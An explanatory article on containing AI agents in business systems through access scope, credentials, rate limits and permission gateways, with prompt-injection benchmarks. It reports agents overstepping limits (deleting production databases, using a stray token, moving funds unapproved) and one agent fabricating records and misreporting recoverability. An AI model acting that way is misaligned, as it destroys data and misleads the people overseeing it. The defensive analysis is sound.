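# Containing AI Agents in Business Systems: Access Limits, Credentials, Read-Only Modes and Pause Switches

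## What containment is and why agents need it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as a database query, a payment interface or an email sender. An agent can issue a refund or change a record itself, whereas a chatbot writes a reply and leaves a person to act on it. Containment means restricting what an agent can do through limits outside the model, which hold whatever the model decides. For example, a payment system can refuse any refund above $200, and a database account can let the agent read orders but not delete them. These limits reduce the agent's blast radius, which is the most harm it can cause before someone stops it, given its access, speed and limits.

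The case for containment starts from the distinction between models and tools in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). The model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while the tools determine whether that tendency leads to harm. For example, an agent that can only analyse data may mislead its user, but it cannot wipe a database.

### The agent loop

In an invented example, a retailer's refund agent handles 2,000 customer requests on an ordinary day. It grants refunds for 600 of them, averaging $50 each, for a total of $30,000. The agent can read orders, pay refunds and email customers, and it relies on a model run by an outside vendor. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent goes through four steps.

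1. **Read.** Ordinary software around the model assembles a text: the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message, a description of each tool and whatever has happened so far.
2. **Decide.** The model takes in that text and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, here a look-up of the customer's order.
3. **Call the tool.** The surrounding software sends the request to the order system, together with a credential, which is anything that proves identity or grants access, such as a password, key or token.
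4. **Read the result.** The software adds the order record to the text, and the loop starts again. On the next pass the model may request a $50 refund, and on the one after that an email to the customer.

The software supplies the credential when it calls the tool. The order system receives no information about the cracked kettle or the model's reasons. It checks the credential and the request, then acts or refuses. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool plus the login details, or a tool for running code plus the right tokens. Missing credentials can hold up an agent's work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code, found that requests for missing credentials or access made up 12% of the times the agent stopped on its own.

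### Training, instructions and monitoring

Containment is easy to confuse with other ways developers make agents safer, such as training, which changes the model itself so that it makes fewer bad decisions. Anthropic trains its models to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and describes this as a complement to external safeguards such as permission systems. That seems right. If training cut the refund agent's serious errors to one in every 100,000 requests, the agent would still make one about every 50 days at 2,000 requests a day, and the cost of that error would depend on what the payment system allowed.

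Instructions alone don't reliably limit what an agent does. The retailer can write into the agent's prompt that it must never refund more than $200 without a manager's consent, and the model will usually comply. But the model receives that instruction as text, along with the customer's message and the results from tools, and generates its next output from all of it. Nothing checks that output against the instruction. If the model requests a $5,000 refund, the software passes the request to the payment service, which never received the instruction and issues the refund. To enforce the $200 limit, the retailer's engineers have to put it somewhere the model cannot override it, such as the payment service's own settings or a gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools and allows, refuses or holds each call by fixed rules.

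Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) reports that in July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database after a user told it to leave the live system alone. The agent then tried to generate fake records to hide the deletion, and wrongly told the user that the data was unrecoverable. In April 2026, another agent overrode explicit safety instructions and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car-rental software vendor. Two incidents cannot show how often agents ignore instructions, but in both cases the agent kept its access throughout, so the instruction was the only safeguard. Instructions are still worth writing because they help the agent avoid calls that a gateway would refuse, and they can cover matters of judgement that no fixed rule captures.

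Monitoring records what an agent does and alerts someone when something looks wrong. But Halamish and Tokarev (2026) point out in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that an agent can finish a destructive action in the time an alert takes to fire. Monitoring counts as containment only when the alert automatically cuts off the agent's access.

Containment cannot make a permitted action correct. A $50 refund to the wrong customer passes every check described so far. There is also some dispute about how much of an agent outside limits can control. Cyera, a security vendor, divides the blast radius into the data an agent can reach, the tools it can invoke, the identity it runs under and the intent it infers. It argues that only the data can be measured and bounded without giving up the autonomy that makes the agent useful. That claim is too strong, because a refund cap bounds a tool and a narrow account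 bounds an identity, whatever the model has inferred. Halamish and Tokarev, who wrote for the same company, themselves recommend limiting an agent's authority to that of the user it represents and capping its rate of calls.

### Three causes of harm

A model can pick the wrong action even when nobody attacks and every service works. Halamish and Tokarev cite a user who asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position. By the user's account, the agent wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, into another trading account without the user's approval. That was nearly the whole available balance.

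Prompt injection is different because someone intends the harm. An attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The refund agent reads messages from strangers all day, and one message could contain a false statement that head office has approved a $900 goodwill payment. Stein notes that the attack needs a route for the hostile text and a tool to act on it, and the refund agent has both.

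Harm can also start with a failing tool or vendor. For example, the order system returns an out-of-date record, the payment service fails to respond, or the company that runs the model has an outage. The agent may then do the wrong thing even if its decision was sensible given the information it had.

Different kinds of failure need different remedies. A filter for hostile text does not prevent ordinary mistakes, and a better model does not prevent a payment service outage. But a daily limit on total refunds holds in all of these cases, because the payment system enforces it regardless of why the agent made the call.

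Halamish and Tokarev tried to count how often agents do damage without an attacker, which is hard to establish. They collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026 from incident databases, the security press, safety research and practitioners' own accounts. They cleaned and sorted the reports with a series of prompts to an AI model, reviewed the results by hand, and verified 344 cases as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an autonomous system caused harm in a company's live systems with no attacker involved. The largest group of severe cases, 65 according to their text, involved deleted data or code. In almost all of these, a coding agent could run destructive commands without a confirmation step.

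This count comes from a security vendor and is rough. The three main categories add up to 218, with no explanation of how that relates to the 188 cases, and the chart shows 69 deletions while the text gives 65. The cases even include stalled robotaxis. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection leans towards incidents dramatic enough for someone to report. By contrast, Channel Dive reported that StackGen, which sells an operations platform, searched almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine documented cases since last year of agents wiping data or destroying live systems. Neither figure can be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The 188 cases are more useful as evidence that agents' own mistakes deserve as much design effort as attacks do.

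### Older principles

People were limiting programs in case they went wrong long before AI agents existed. By 1975 computer scientists had written down two principles that still apply almost unchanged. One is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. Its main purpose has always been to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when there is no attacker. The refund agent needs to read orders but not to change prices, so under least privilege its account has no permission to change them.

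Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The alternative is to allow everything except what a rule forbids. Both approaches can produce identical permissions, but they differ when someone makes a mistake. If the retailer's engineers leave a necessary tool off a list of permitted tools, refunds stop and somebody complains within the hour, whereas a dangerous tool left off a list of forbidden ones has no visible effect until the agent uses it.

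Reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, also assume that every part will fail at some point. A refund in the invented example needs the order system, the payment service, the email service and the model vendor. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are working about 99.6% of the time, and on average two or three of the day's 600 refunds will hit a broken part. Real outages cluster, so the retailer is more likely to see no failures for weeks and then several hundred in an afternoon.

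### Official advice and actual use

Six cyber agencies applied these ideas to agents in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which they released on 1 May 2026. CISA (2026), the United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists its partners as the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They sort the risks into five categories:

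- **Privilege:** an agent holds more access than its job requires, or someone steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for instance because the system checks permissions at start-up and never again.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it.
- **Structural:** a fault spreads through connected agents, tools and outside components.
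- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct which component or decision caused an outcome.

These categories mostly describe where a weakness lies, while the three causes above describe what triggers the harm. One incident can therefore fall under several categories, as the agencies' procurement scenario does. In it, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the workflow and inherits everything the agent can do, including altering contracts and approving payments. The logs record the activity as a trusted agent's, which delays detection. Security specialists call this pattern the confused deputy, in which someone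 without authority gets a trusted program to use its authority for them. With least privilege, the attacker would have gained only the access the purchasing job needed, and a payment ceiling would have capped the loss.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. They also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It is unclear how literally they mean this. In their conclusion, they soften it to *beginning* with low-risk tasks, and they recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which an organisation following the stricter wording would never need. They also note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They probably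 want organisations to start small and expect many to go further.

Stein tracked public tools built to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and found that tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of public servers offering tools that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein measured use by downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool.

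Anthropic's figures are less alarming. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, so the averages are a poor guide to an agent in customer service. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. If the refund agent makes one look-up and sends one email for each of its 2,000 daily requests, and pays its 600 refunds, emails make up 43% of its 4,600 daily calls.

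Surveys of companies show both gaps in control over AI and signs of caution. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI can act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in approval and control. In another survey, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, according to Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. Among firms that deploy autonomous agents, the share that let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, according to Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Such a large drop in one month may be due as much to who answered as to any change of mind.

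Retailers seem to be among the careful companies. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), 90% of them restrict agents to looking things up. The invented retailer, whose agent pays refunds, is in the minority. A single $50 refund is arguably a low-risk action, but an agent that pays 600 of them a day and reads customers' order histories is hard to describe as low-risk and non-sensitive. Read strictly, the agencies' advice would limit this agent to look-ups too. If the retailer lets it pay refunds, it has to allow for the usual $30,000 a day and decide how much more the agent could pay out on a bad day.

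## Access scope: which systems, data and actions an agent can reach

An agent's access scope is the set of systems, data and actions that its permissions allow. How much a refund agent could pay out if something went wrong depends first on this scope. A permission states who may do what to which resource under which conditions. "The refund agent may pay refunds" is too loose because it leaves out the resource and the conditions. A tighter permission would let the agent return money to the card used for an order, once per order, up to the price paid and never above $200.

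Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their research survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that connecting an agent to a tool does not authorise everything the tool can do. Permission for one step also does not carry over to the next. For example, an agent allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it to anyone.

### The overlap of user, agent and task

An agent's effective scope should be the overlap of what the user, the agent and the task each allow. Let U be the actions open to the user, A the actions open to the agent's own account, and T the actions the task calls for. The effective scope is then

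E = U ∩ A ∩ T

which means that an action goes ahead only if it belongs to all three sets. In the invented example, the agent's account can read every customer's orders and refund up to $200. The customer with the cracked kettle may see only his own orders, and his complaint concerns one of them. The overlap is permission to read that order and refund its $50.

Leaving out any of the sets opens a gap. Without U, a customer could get the agent to reveal someone else's address. Without A, an agent that sorts a finance director's email would inherit her power to approve payments. The gap without T is less obvious. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but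 nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

T is also the hardest set to write down, because people usually describe a task in a sentence, while U and A already exist as account settings. For refunds, ordinary software can define most of T. The customer logs in and picks an order, and the software fixes the order number before the model reads the complaint. For open-ended work, someone has to guess in advance which actions the job will need, or a model has to work it out.

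### The confused deputy

A system that leaves out U is open to the confused deputy problem, as in the agencies' procurement scenario. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case, in which a Fortran compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory that also held a billing file. A user without access to that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. In the agent version from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent runs the query because it has access for its administrative work.

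*Proof-of-Continuity* also formally defines a confused deputy as one that exercises a privilege it holds because a user who lacks that privilege sent a request. Taken literally, this covers every legitimate refund, since the customer cannot move the retailer's money and the agent does so at the customer's request. The definition works better if the user's privileges include what they are entitled to receive as well as what they can do themselves. The retailer's policy entitles the customer to one refund on an eligible order, so the agent can pay that refund but becomes a confused deputy if it pays a second.

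The same thing can happen between agents. An agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language models as especially prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. Suppose the retailer adds a marketing agent with no access to payments, and the marketing agent asks the refund agent to send a customer a $100 goodwill payment. The payment will go through if the payment service checks only the refund agent's permissions.

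*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes allowing only the actions that every party in the chain of requests is permitted to take, so the marketing agent's lack of payment access blocks the payment. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) builds a similar rule into the permits that agents pass to one another, so that authority cannot grow along the chain. A passed-on permit must cover the same action and resource as the original, allow no more calls, last no longer, and leave fewer further hand-offs.

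### Where to enforce scope

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which least privilege applies: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the call contains (such as the recipient or the amount), what data comes back, and what authority a helper agent receives. No single checkpoint covers all five.

The easiest control to apply is the list of tools the agent can use. If the software around the model offers no tool for changing prices, the model has no direct way to change one. But the list doesn't limit how the agent uses each tool, and most of the danger lies in the arguments it passes. The same email tool can answer a customer or send the customer database to a stranger. General-purpose tools such as a command line weaken the list further, since one entry can allow thousands of actions. Lists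 also go out of date. A connector that only reads data today may be able to write data after its next update, so OpenAI advises keeping new actions switched off until their owner has reviewed them.

A gateway can check arguments, such as the amount of a refund, and count calls across a session, but it controls only the calls that pass through it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gateway offered as a proxy, a relay that needs no change to the agent's code, and notes that in this form it cannot protect tools built into the agent. If the refund agent's software also holds a key to the payment service, it can bypass the gateway by calling the service directly. A gateway also cannot control what a tool does after receiving an approved request.

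The target system's own permissions apply whichever route a call takes, so OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, with payment thresholds in the payment system and bans on unsafe code changes in the code repository. However, these systems usually have no information about the task. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The software records this limit correctly, but then issues the agent a credential that permits sending any mail. Although each component works as designed, the mail service accepts the credential and would deliver any message to anyone.

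Network rules limit where the agent's computer can connect. The refund agent needs to reach only the order system, the payment service, the email service and the model vendor. Blocking everything else prevents a hijacked agent from uploading customer records to an attacker's server, although the agent could still email them. Network rules also fail if someone sets them up wrongly. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and that Anthropic's models compromised three organisations' systems.

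### Keeping production and test apart

Production means the live systems that customers use. A test environment is a separate copy where mistakes do not matter. The separation protects production only if an agent in the test environment cannot reach the live systems. A label on the database or an instruction in the prompt does not block that access.

On 28 July 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website. The developer's post, part of which appears in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), says this took ten minutes. A Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes the steps. The developer connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a program for managing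 database structures, to compare two versions of the structure. For this comparison Prisma needs a scratch database that it can empty and rebuild, and the agent gave it the address of the live database.

Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt them from outdated instructions. Two tables disappeared because the instructions did not include them. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it was its own fault. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

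The command was `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison. A gateway that blocked commands containing words such as "drop" or "delete" would have let it through. A database account without permission to drop tables would have blocked the reset, and an agent with access only to a test copy could have made the same mistake with almost no damage. People make this mistake as well. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when a set-up error on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real. The automation then erased the live site, including a database with years of course data.

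Separating test systems from production cannot help with work that has to happen in production, such as the refund agent's payments to real customers. Test copies are also a risk if they contain real customer data, because engineers tend to guard them less carefully.

### Rate and value limits

A permission that allows any number of refunds has a much larger scope than one that allows a hundred. Limits on rate and value therefore belong with the other conditions of a permission. For the refund agent, the loss from a fault is

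loss = refunds made before the stop × value of each refund

Suppose a fault makes the agent pay 10 wrong refunds a minute, at $50 each, and 40 minutes pass before someone stops it. The 400 refunds cost $20,000. If the payment service allows only 100 refunds an hour, the agent reaches the limit after 10 minutes and the loss is $5,000, even if it still takes someone 40 minutes to stop the agent.

That limit is on the number of refunds, so it works less well if an attacker asks for the largest refund the system allows. The table shows the loss over the same 40 minutes, assuming every refund in that time is wrong.

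| Limit in the payment service | Loss at $50 a refund | Loss at $200 a refund |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| 100 refunds an hour | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| $5,000 an hour | $5,000 | $5,000 |

These figures assume that the service counts refunds over the previous 60 minutes. If it instead resets the count on the hour, a fault that begins at 10:50 can produce 100 refunds before 11:00 and another 100 right after, doubling the loss to $10,000.

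Several agents may also share a job. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is authorized to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others. Each may buy one item, so together they can buy two without either exceeding its limit. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before acting. Checking the allowance and reserving it must be a single step, or two agents could both claim the last item. If the retailer runs five copies of its refund agent, the payment service should apply one limit to all five.

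Setting the limit too low would hurt ordinary customers. The usual 600 refunds a day average 50 an hour over a twelve-hour day, so a limit of 100 an hour leaves room for a busy afternoon but not for a product recall. A limit high enough for a recall would allow more damage on every other day. The hourly limit also does nothing about a slow fault. Twenty wrong refunds an hour would cost $24,000 in a day but might not reach the limit, so the retailer also needs a daily limit.

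Look-ups need limits too. An agent that handles 2,000 requests a day should not need to read 100,000 orders. But limiting the number of calls doesn't help when a single call can do all the damage, as the wiped database shows.

### Limits on combinations

Some permissions are reasonably safe alone but dangerous together. An agent that can read private data cannot leak it without a way to send it out, and an outside attacker needs a way to get instructions to the agent. The developer Simon Willison named the combination of private data, untrusted text and outward communication the "lethal trifecta".

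Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes things or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them. Meta's C is broader than Willison's outward communication because it also covers changes such as payments and deletions.

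Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack through spam. The developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A. Running it in a test environment without private data removes B. Restricting replies to trusted recipients, or having a person check each draft, removes C. The combination can also change during a session. For example, an agent can browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

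The refund agent has all three properties. It reads messages from strangers, has access to customers' orders, and pays money and sends emails. The retailer could restrict refunds to the original card and emails to the address on the order. This would stop an outsider from collecting money or data, but not a dishonest customer who wrote the untrusted message and owns the card. To stop him, the payment service has to check that the order exists, that he has not already had a refund, and that the amount is no more than he paid. Fixed checks like these could count as reliable validation under Meta's wording, though they cannot verify his claim that the kettle was cracked.

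Engineers can also program a gateway to block certain combinations of permissions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AGENTCAP refuses a permission if the agent already holds a conflicting one in the same session. A separate program checks the rules before they are deployed. In a customer-service example with eight permissions, the rules banned six of the 28 possible pairs. Fifty permissions would produce 1,225 pairs. The checking program also found that the permission to delete a customer was unusable because its conditions contradicted each other.

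AGENTCAP cannot express Meta's rule exactly. Meta allows an agent to combine any two of three groups of permissions but not all three, while AGENTCAP converts that ban into a ban on each pair. Under this stricter version, a refund agent could not read a customer's order and email that customer in the same session.

The Rule of Two concerns attacks, and Meta says it does not protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. The agent that wiped its developer's database appears to have satisfied the rule. It had access to a live system and could change it, but no account of the case mentions hostile text.

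### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own agent, make changes in mid-December 2025, according to The Decoder. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people. But it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and human error had made those broader than expected, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

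Amazon confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management feature had gone down, but rejected the newspaper's explanation. In its public reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, which tracks cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble when someone used any other developer tool or acted manually.

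The "misconfigured role" and "AI error" explanations are compatible. Kiro decided to request the deletion, and AWS's systems accepted it because the role allowed it. If the Financial Times account is right, a narrower role would have prevented the interruption, because the systems would have rejected the deletion. A more modest plan from Kiro would also have prevented it, because the excess permissions would have gone unused, as they presumably had until then.

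Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that does not show that a person would have chosen to. An engineer asked to make a limited change might have hesitated before deleting the whole environment, but an outsider cannot judge this without knowing what the engineers asked Kiro to do. The internal review that The Decoder mentions might settle the question.

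The effective-scope formula shows the weakness more exactly than either label. Kiro worked with its operator's permissions, so A was no narrower than U, and U was itself too wide, which left their overlap too wide as well. Only T could have narrowed it, and apparently no system limited Kiro to the changes its task required. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access, which adds a condition to the permission and would work equally well against a careless engineer.

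The two sides also disagree about whether there was another incident. The Decoder reports that multiple Amazon employees confirmed one involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. That denial may not cover an incident elsewhere in the company, but the public evidence does not establish whether one occurred.

### Experiments with task-level permissions

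Models manage their own permissions badly when under attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 ordinary requests, each with five injected attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent decided step by step and 79.05% when it made a plan first. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's.

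Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use only the access each task required, which cut errors involving excess access from 4.56% to 0.79%. They conclude that training does not replace permission checks or sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment).

Progent adds those checks outside the model, with rules that change from task to task. It works in three steps.

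1. A model reads the user's request, before the agent has seen any outside material, and writes rules listing the tools and arguments the task needs.
2. Ordinary code compares every call with the rules and blocks any call that matches none of them.
3. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A logic program checks whether they would allow any call that the old rules did not. If not, they take effect at once. Otherwise they need approval.

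Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent can only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. This change requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules automatically narrow to allow posts only to that name. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent has no permission to send email. If the instruction leads the model to propose adding that permission, the logic program flags the change for approval.

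The main test of such systems is AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used it to compare Progent with AGENTCAP, which uses rules that people write in advance. AGENTCAP also tracks where important arguments came from. For example, it allows a payment to a recipient named in the user's request but blocks one to a recipient who appears only in a document the agent has read.

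| Test on AgentDojo | Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Tasks completed under attack, without and with the system |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | little change |
| Progent, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | 45.6% → about 5% | 73.6% → 59.6% |
| AGENTCAP, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
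| AGENTCAP, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |

Progent did noticeably worse in a rival team's tests than in its own developers' tests. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, the rival team, attribute the lost tasks to Progent's practice of restricting arguments to values predictable from the request, which blocks legitimate calls that use other values. They also restored two attack tasks that Progent's released code leaves out, which may account for some of the difference in attack success. Both teams had an interest in the result because each was testing its own system against a competitor's.

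Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% attack success rate on a version that accepted every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. With only the initial rules, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, none succeeded. Only 6% of updates required approval, so the reviewer's workload was fairly light. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones.

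These figures probably overstate the protection a company would get. The people who wrote AGENTCAP's rules had read the benchmark's task descriptions, whereas the retailer would have to write its rules before seeing the complaints its agent will handle. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Even for the attacks they tried, no successes in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

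Neither system stops attacks that only change what the agent writes, or attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write, and that hostile text may lead its update mechanism to loosen those rules. The approval step is supposed to catch this, but it depends on the approver's judgement.

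### Does narrow scope make agents useless?

People who run agents often object that an agent is valuable because it can find its own way to a goal, and that every restriction removes some of the possible ways. Experiments partly support this objection. When there was no attack, AGENTCAP reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4, while Progent reduced it by about 13 points in the same tests. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that keeps applications separate from one another, reduced task success by up to 34%, according to *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026). That paper's own system, SEAgent, matched the success rate of an unprotected agent.

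The loss in performance therefore depends heavily on the design. If the refund agent's success rate fell by 7.2 percentage points, about 144 more of its 2,000 daily requests would go to staff. The extra staff time would be a real expense, but the agent would still handle most requests. The retailer would probably do better than the benchmark, because refunds follow a few patterns and its engineers can adjust the rules whenever a legitimate call fails.

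Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Both gateways tell the agent why they refused a request, so it can look for another way to finish the job. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing plans before granting access, because a less intrusive plan may do equally well. For example, the refund agent may need to know whether a customer often reports broken goods. It could read his entire order history or call a tool that returns only the number of past claims. The second plan gives the agent less access without making the customer worse off.

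Excessive restrictions can also make security worse. OpenAI warns that controls that hinder legitimate work may push people towards tools with less oversight. It recommends starting with a clearly defined purpose, telling operators which limit blocked a task, and widening access as there is more evidence that the limits work.

The objection is strongest for exploratory work such as programming, where neither the user nor the agent knows at the start which files and commands the job will need. A detailed list of permitted actions would be out of date within minutes. It then makes more sense to restrict the environment than the individual actions. A coding agent can have almost complete freedom inside a disposable copy of the system, as long as nothing in the copy, such as a forgotten password in a settings file, gives it access to the live system.

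## Credentials: what the agent can prove and use

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car-rental software vendor, using a forgotten access token, a credential that lets its holder make certain calls. Nobody had given the agent access to that database. It found the token in a file unrelated to its task.

### The PocketOS deletion

The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, places the deletion on Friday 24 April 2026, though some reports give the 25th. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with a cloud company called Railway. Crane describes these steps:

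1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a test environment that imitates production, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services.
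4. It sent Railway a single deletion request with the token attached. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. The backups disappeared from view too.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such explanations after the event.

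The next morning, customers arrived to collect vehicles, but the car-rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the missing data. Earlier coverage, such as Techzine's, predates the recovery and describes months of data as partly lost.

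Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token by action, environment or resource, so that every token had full control. Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists four levels of access:

- **Account:** everything in the user's account, across all its workspaces.
- **Workspace:** everything in one workspace, such as a team's.
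- **Project:** a single project, which the user can narrow further to one environment.
- **OAuth:** whatever permissions a user grants to an outside app. OAuth is a common standard for letting one program use another service on someone's behalf.

Crane's token had account-level access, the widest level. Abdelwahab argues that the right level existed but concedes that Railway's token-creation screens did not make the choice obvious. Crane is therefore wrong that tokens had no narrower levels, but he has a point about actions, because the first three levels limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions permissions for particular actions only under OAuth. If Crane needed to manage the web addresses of live services, even a project token would have had to cover production, where the database was, and might still have allowed the deletion.

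They also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and concludes that PocketOS had no real backups. Abdelwahab replies that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Railway on this point. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had not told Crane whether recovery was possible, so he had good reason to think the data was lost.

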